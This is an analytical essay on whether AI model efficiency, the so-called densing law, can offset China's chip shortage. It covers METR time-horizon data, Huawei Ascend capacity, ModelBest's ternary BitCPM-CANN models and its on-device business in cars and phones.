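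Some Chinese press reports say that METR, an American organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has independently confirmed the densing law. They rely on a doubling time of 88.6 days in METR (2026), which looks close to the law's 95 to 107 days.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The calculation doesn't include model size, so if a company doubled its models' time horizon by building a model ten times larger, METR's trend would rise just as it would if the company had found a more efficient method.

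The 88.6-day doubling time is also the shortest of three estimates and covers only models released since 2024. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 196 days for those since 2019, so yearly growth is about 17-fold, 7-fold or 3.6-fold depending on the starting point. The choice of tasks also matters, as METR's previous set gave 109 days for models released since 2024. More recent models are harder to place because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, that the abilities useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

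METR's tasks could still provide a fair test of the law. Researchers would have to pick a fixed time horizon, say one hour, and track the size of the smallest open model that reaches it. METR has already tested several open models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but its trend follows the most capable models, whatever their size.

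## Chip limits and larger rivals

If efficiency decides who wins, companies with few chips should be able to keep up with companies that have many. China is a good place to test this because US export controls have made advanced chips scarce there.

### The compute gap

Since October 2022 the US government has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China. It later extended the rules to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the limits. The controls also cover chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor.

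China's main substitute is Huawei's Ascend line. Huawei has to use older manufacturing processes than Nvidia and can't get enough memory. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The gap may widen. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, or about 100 times as much computing power in total.

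Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They counted the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then combined this with Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Their 90 percent interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

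The national figures are also lopsided. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total and eight times what Horinger has now.

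Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, also puts the American hardware advantage at about sevenfold, and says the leading US labs are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. Such a short lead despite so much more hardware is some evidence that Chinese labs use their chips well. But they may also be learning from American models, so it is unclear how much of the short lead is due to efficiency.

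### Who connects efficiency with chips

Zeng himself does not seem to have presented efficiency as an answer to export controls. He uses chips only as an analogy, and his practical arguments concern cost, speed and privacy. When 杨 and colleagues asked him in 2024 about the race with the United States, he didn't mention chips.

In the same article, Liu Zhiyuan called for a "lithography machine" for large models. A lithography machine prints circuits onto silicon, and China can't buy the most advanced ones. Liu said that Chinese scientists understand the principles, but that the country is stuck because it has been weaker at building systems and platforms. He saw the same weakness in AI. He said that OpenAI credited hundreds of people on ChatGPT, but that the core team for its video model Sora had only 13 because OpenAI had by then automated much of the groundwork.

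So Liu was talking mainly about saving engineers' time. A better platform would help a lab make fewer mistakes and waste fewer chips, but it wouldn't give the lab more chips.

Li Dahai instead compares model density with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *2026北京国际车展*, an article by the journalist Li Wenyao (2026), Li Dahai says density is improving five times as fast. This works if Moore's law means a doubling every 18 months, which is about five times the 3.5 months density takes to double. The comparison is a reasonable argument for phones, whose memory grows slowly. Apple's top iPhone went from 8 gigabytes in 2023 to 12 in 2025, so most of the improvement in what a phone can do has to come from the model. The comparison is a weaker answer to export controls, because Nvidia's customers get denser models as well as better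 chips.

The most direct link between ModelBest's work and China's chip problem is a set of models called BitCPM-CANN.

### Training on Huawei's chips

OpenBMB's *BitCPM-CANN-3B* describes four models with 0.5B to 8B parameters that the team trained on Huawei's Ascend 910B. CANN is Huawei's software for programming these chips. As in the compressed MiniCPM4 models, the parameters take only three values (−1, 0 and 1), and each group of parameters shares a scaling factor.

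Such a model is hard to train because the usual algorithm makes tiny changes to the parameters, and rounding normally erases them. The team used a standard trick called the straight-through estimator. The model rounds its parameters when it makes a prediction, but the algorithm ignores the rounding when it works out how to adjust them. The team then used distillation to recover some of the lost quality.

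OpenBMB compared the results with the ordinary MiniCPM4 models on 11 tests:

| Size | Ordinary model | Three-value model | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 81.3 | 77.8 | 95.7% |
| 3B | 74.4 | 72.3 | 97.2% |
| 1B | 65.3 | 63.4 | 97.1% |
| 0.5B | 57.7 | 52.0 | 90.1% |

The percentages slightly overstate the compressed models' ability, since random guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. The smallest model scored 43.6 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing would score about 50.

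A comparison across sizes is more useful for a phone maker. OpenBMB says the method cuts memory use about sixfold, so the 8B version should need around 2.7 gigabytes. An ordinary 3B model needs about 6 gigabytes and scores lower, so the bigger compressed model is the better choice when memory is fixed. The advantage would be smaller against a model stored at 4 bits per parameter, a format that is already common. Users also have to pick the right download, because the standard files still store the three values as ordinary long numbers and save no memory.

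None of this reduces the computing power needed for training. The three-value models trained about 5 percent more slowly than ordinary ones on the same chips. OpenBMB doesn't state which chips the ordinary MiniCPM4 models were trained on, so BitCPM-CANN doesn't show that ModelBest can do without Nvidia chips.

It does show that Ascend chips can train a decent 8B model, despite their poor reputation. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

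The speeds OpenBMB reports also suggest that the national compute gap matters little for models this small. In a 16-chip test on the newer Ascend 910C, each chip processed about 1,340 tokens a second with the 8B model. At that speed, a thousand such chips would process MiniCPM4's 8 trillion training tokens in about 69 days. All the 910Cs at Horinger could in theory do it in 16 hours. Real training is slower, and the experiments beforehand add a lot of time, but a company that only wants to build 8B models can manage despite China's chip shortage, which is a much bigger obstacle for a company trying to match the best American models.

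### ModelBest's bet on devices

ModelBest has chosen the easier of these problems. In an August 2026 letter, the company said it had first pursued parameter scale, then settled on efficiency and on-device models. This fits Zeng's recollection that the early cloud models burned money.

Cars are the most developed part of the business. Li Wenyao reports that ModelBest's models are used in the Geely Galaxy M9, which went on sale in September 2025, and the Changan Mazda EZ-60, which reached customers a month later. SAIC Volkswagen and GAC have also chosen the company as a supplier. At the 2026 Beijing auto show, ModelBest launched SuperMate, an assistant that runs entirely on the car's own hardware. When a passenger in a demonstration mentioned feeling carsick, the system opened a window and softened the suspension.

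Lei Shengtao, the chief operating officer, acknowledged that drivers want to know whether the model in the car can do what a cloud model does, and that carmakers ask why a large model takes 0.8 seconds to recognise something their old image software recognised in 0.5. Carmakers also want the system to be cheap. A denser model helps with all of these demands.

ModelBest aims to have its models in 300,000 cars by the end of 2026. China builds over 30 million cars a year, so this would be about 1 percent of annual production. KrASIA has reported that a ModelBest model is coming to Samsung phones. Use in robots seems further off, though the company expects cars to become a kind of robot.

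This strategy avoids the worst of the chip shortage, but ModelBest still depends on foreign chips. It has adapted its models to hardware from the American companies Qualcomm, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and from Taiwan's MediaTek. The car computer it developed with Intel uses Intel's newest manufacturing process. Export controls mainly target data-centre chips, so this dependence is not a problem at the moment, but a change in the rules could make it one.

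Investors have backed the plan, putting over 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) into ModelBest in the first half of 2026 at a valuation above 20 billion yuan. One translated 36Kr article gives both figures ten times too high, probably because large sums in Chinese are expressed in units of 100 million. The backers include state funds and industrial companies. Huawei's investment arm, Hubble, invested in 2024, so Huawei has a financial interest in the company as well as in showing that Ascend chips can train good models.

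Even after this fundraising, ModelBest is small compared with the companies that build data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site alone has cost $6.4 billion so far, about nine times what ModelBest raised in the half-year.

ModelBest has not published its revenue, so it is hard to tell whether efficiency is earning it any money. If it earned 1,000 yuan from each of the 300,000 cars, which may well be generous for software, the total would be 300 million yuan, or 6 percent of what investors put in during those six months. The funding shows that investors expect a large market for on-device models, but not that the market exists yet.

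### Why efficiency also helps the largest companies

A more efficient method multiplies whatever computing power a company already has. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws included a version for compute, in which the error falls in proportion to

C^(−0.05)

where C is the computation used in training, spent in the best way. Under this formula, a lab with seven times as much compute as its rival gets an error about 9 percent lower. Now suppose somebody publishes a method that makes all computation go four times as far. Both labs' errors fall by about 7 percent, and the larger lab is still 9 percent ahead.

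To catch up, the smaller lab would need methods seven times as efficient as the larger one's, and would have to stop the larger one from copying them. As a rough guide, if training efficiency improved at the rate the densing law gives for density, a sevenfold advantage would amount to nearly ten months of progress. Few labs can keep their methods secret for that long, and ModelBest doesn't try to.

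Large companies work hard on efficiency too. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. OpenAI can therefore do six to seven times as much of the same work for the same money. It can pass the saving on to customers, which puts pressure on small competitors, or spend it on training a better model.

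One reason a smaller company might still gain more from efficiency is that scarcity may force it to find better methods. This is plausible and consistent with the short American lead, but a lab with more chips can also run more experiments to find good methods of its own.

The other reason seems stronger for products such as car assistants, where customers have a fixed need. A model that detects a child climbing out of a seat only has to work well enough. Once efficiency lets a small company build one, a rival's extra 9 percent is worth little. The carmaker will choose on price, speed and service, so efficiency can decide who wins the contract. For open-ended work such as scientific research or difficult programming, customers keep finding uses for a better model, so the company with more compute keeps its advantage.

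### Borrowed models

Small models may also depend on large ones. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers many questions, and a smaller "student" model trains on the answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The student learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text, but its low training cost doesn't include the cost of the teacher.

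Google trained Gemma-2-9B, one of the densest models in the densing law preprint, to imitate a larger model. ModelBest has also benefited from other companies' models. The data behind the first MiniCPM's late gains included public collections such as UltraChat and SlimOrca, which researchers had built from the answers of OpenAI's models.

The borrowing is more direct in the models that handle images. These combine an image encoder, which turns a picture into a series of numbers, with a language model that processes the numbers much as it processes words. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V 4.5* names Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the language model. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-8B on more than four times as much text as ModelBest used for its own 8B model, and ModelBest got the benefit for free. Even the model that the Stanford students copied in 2024, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, was built on Meta's Llama 3, as its name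 shows.

OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V 4.6* (2026) combines Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B with Google's SigLIP2 image encoder. The choice of Qwen is a little surprising, because ModelBest's own MiniCPM5-1B came out in the same month that OpenBMB opened an online service for the image model, and it scored far higher than Qwen3.5-0.8B on Artificial Analysis' index. The image team may have started before MiniCPM5 was ready, or may have wanted the smaller model to save memory.

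The licences allow this reuse, and building on a good model is efficient. But it weakens the case that efficiency can replace scale, because some of ModelBest's efficiency comes from using models that larger companies have already paid to train. If Alibaba stopped releasing its models, ModelBest would have to use its own language models and pay for more of the training itself.

### Liang, Tang and the market for devices

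Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is perhaps the best person to compare with Zeng, because his company is famous for efficiency. He reportedly stressed the importance of computing power in a four-hour meeting with investors, according to a transcript that circulated in 2026. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the transcript. He had made a similar point on the record in July 2024, when he told the Chinese outlet Waves that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their training methods and data use were each about half as efficient.

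Liang treats efficiency as a way to build larger models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took only about 2.8 million GPU hours to train, but it has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Other companies are also trying to build big models with limited hardware. According to Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips.

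Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the AI company Zhipu, sounds closer to Zeng. He was one of the main speakers at AGI-Next, a January 2026 summit in Beijing that ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers. Tang uses the term "intelligence efficiency" for how much ability a lab gains from a given investment, and argues that adding more data and compute brings shrinking returns. Yet Zhipu builds models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Tang's position supports the weak form of Zeng's view, that labs should get more from what they spend, but gives no reason to think a lab can succeed by spending little.

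ModelBest replies that it is in a different market. Li Dahai told Li Wenyao that cloud models will eventually serve the digital world and device models the physical one. In a car, he would have the device handle anything private or urgent, while the cloud looks up restaurants and traffic. He compares the device to the cerebellum, which controls quick reactions, and the cloud to the brain that does the deep thinking. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the most demanding work to the companies with the most compute.

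Large companies also compete in the market for devices. Google puts its Gemini Nano model into Android phones and offers the Gemma models for anyone to download. Apple has an on-device model of about 3 billion parameters, which it trained to work with only 2 bits per parameter, much as ModelBest did with BitCPM. Alibaba releases small Qwen models that compete directly with MiniCPM. All three can distil small models from their own large ones. Google and Apple also control the software on the phone, so they can install their models without selling them to anyone.

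ModelBest has a better chance with carmakers, who need a supplier to adapt a model to their particular chips and may not want to give their customers' data to a technology giant. Google's services are also mostly unavailable in China, which removes one strong competitor at home. But Alibaba still competes there, and it can afford to give its small models away indefinitely.
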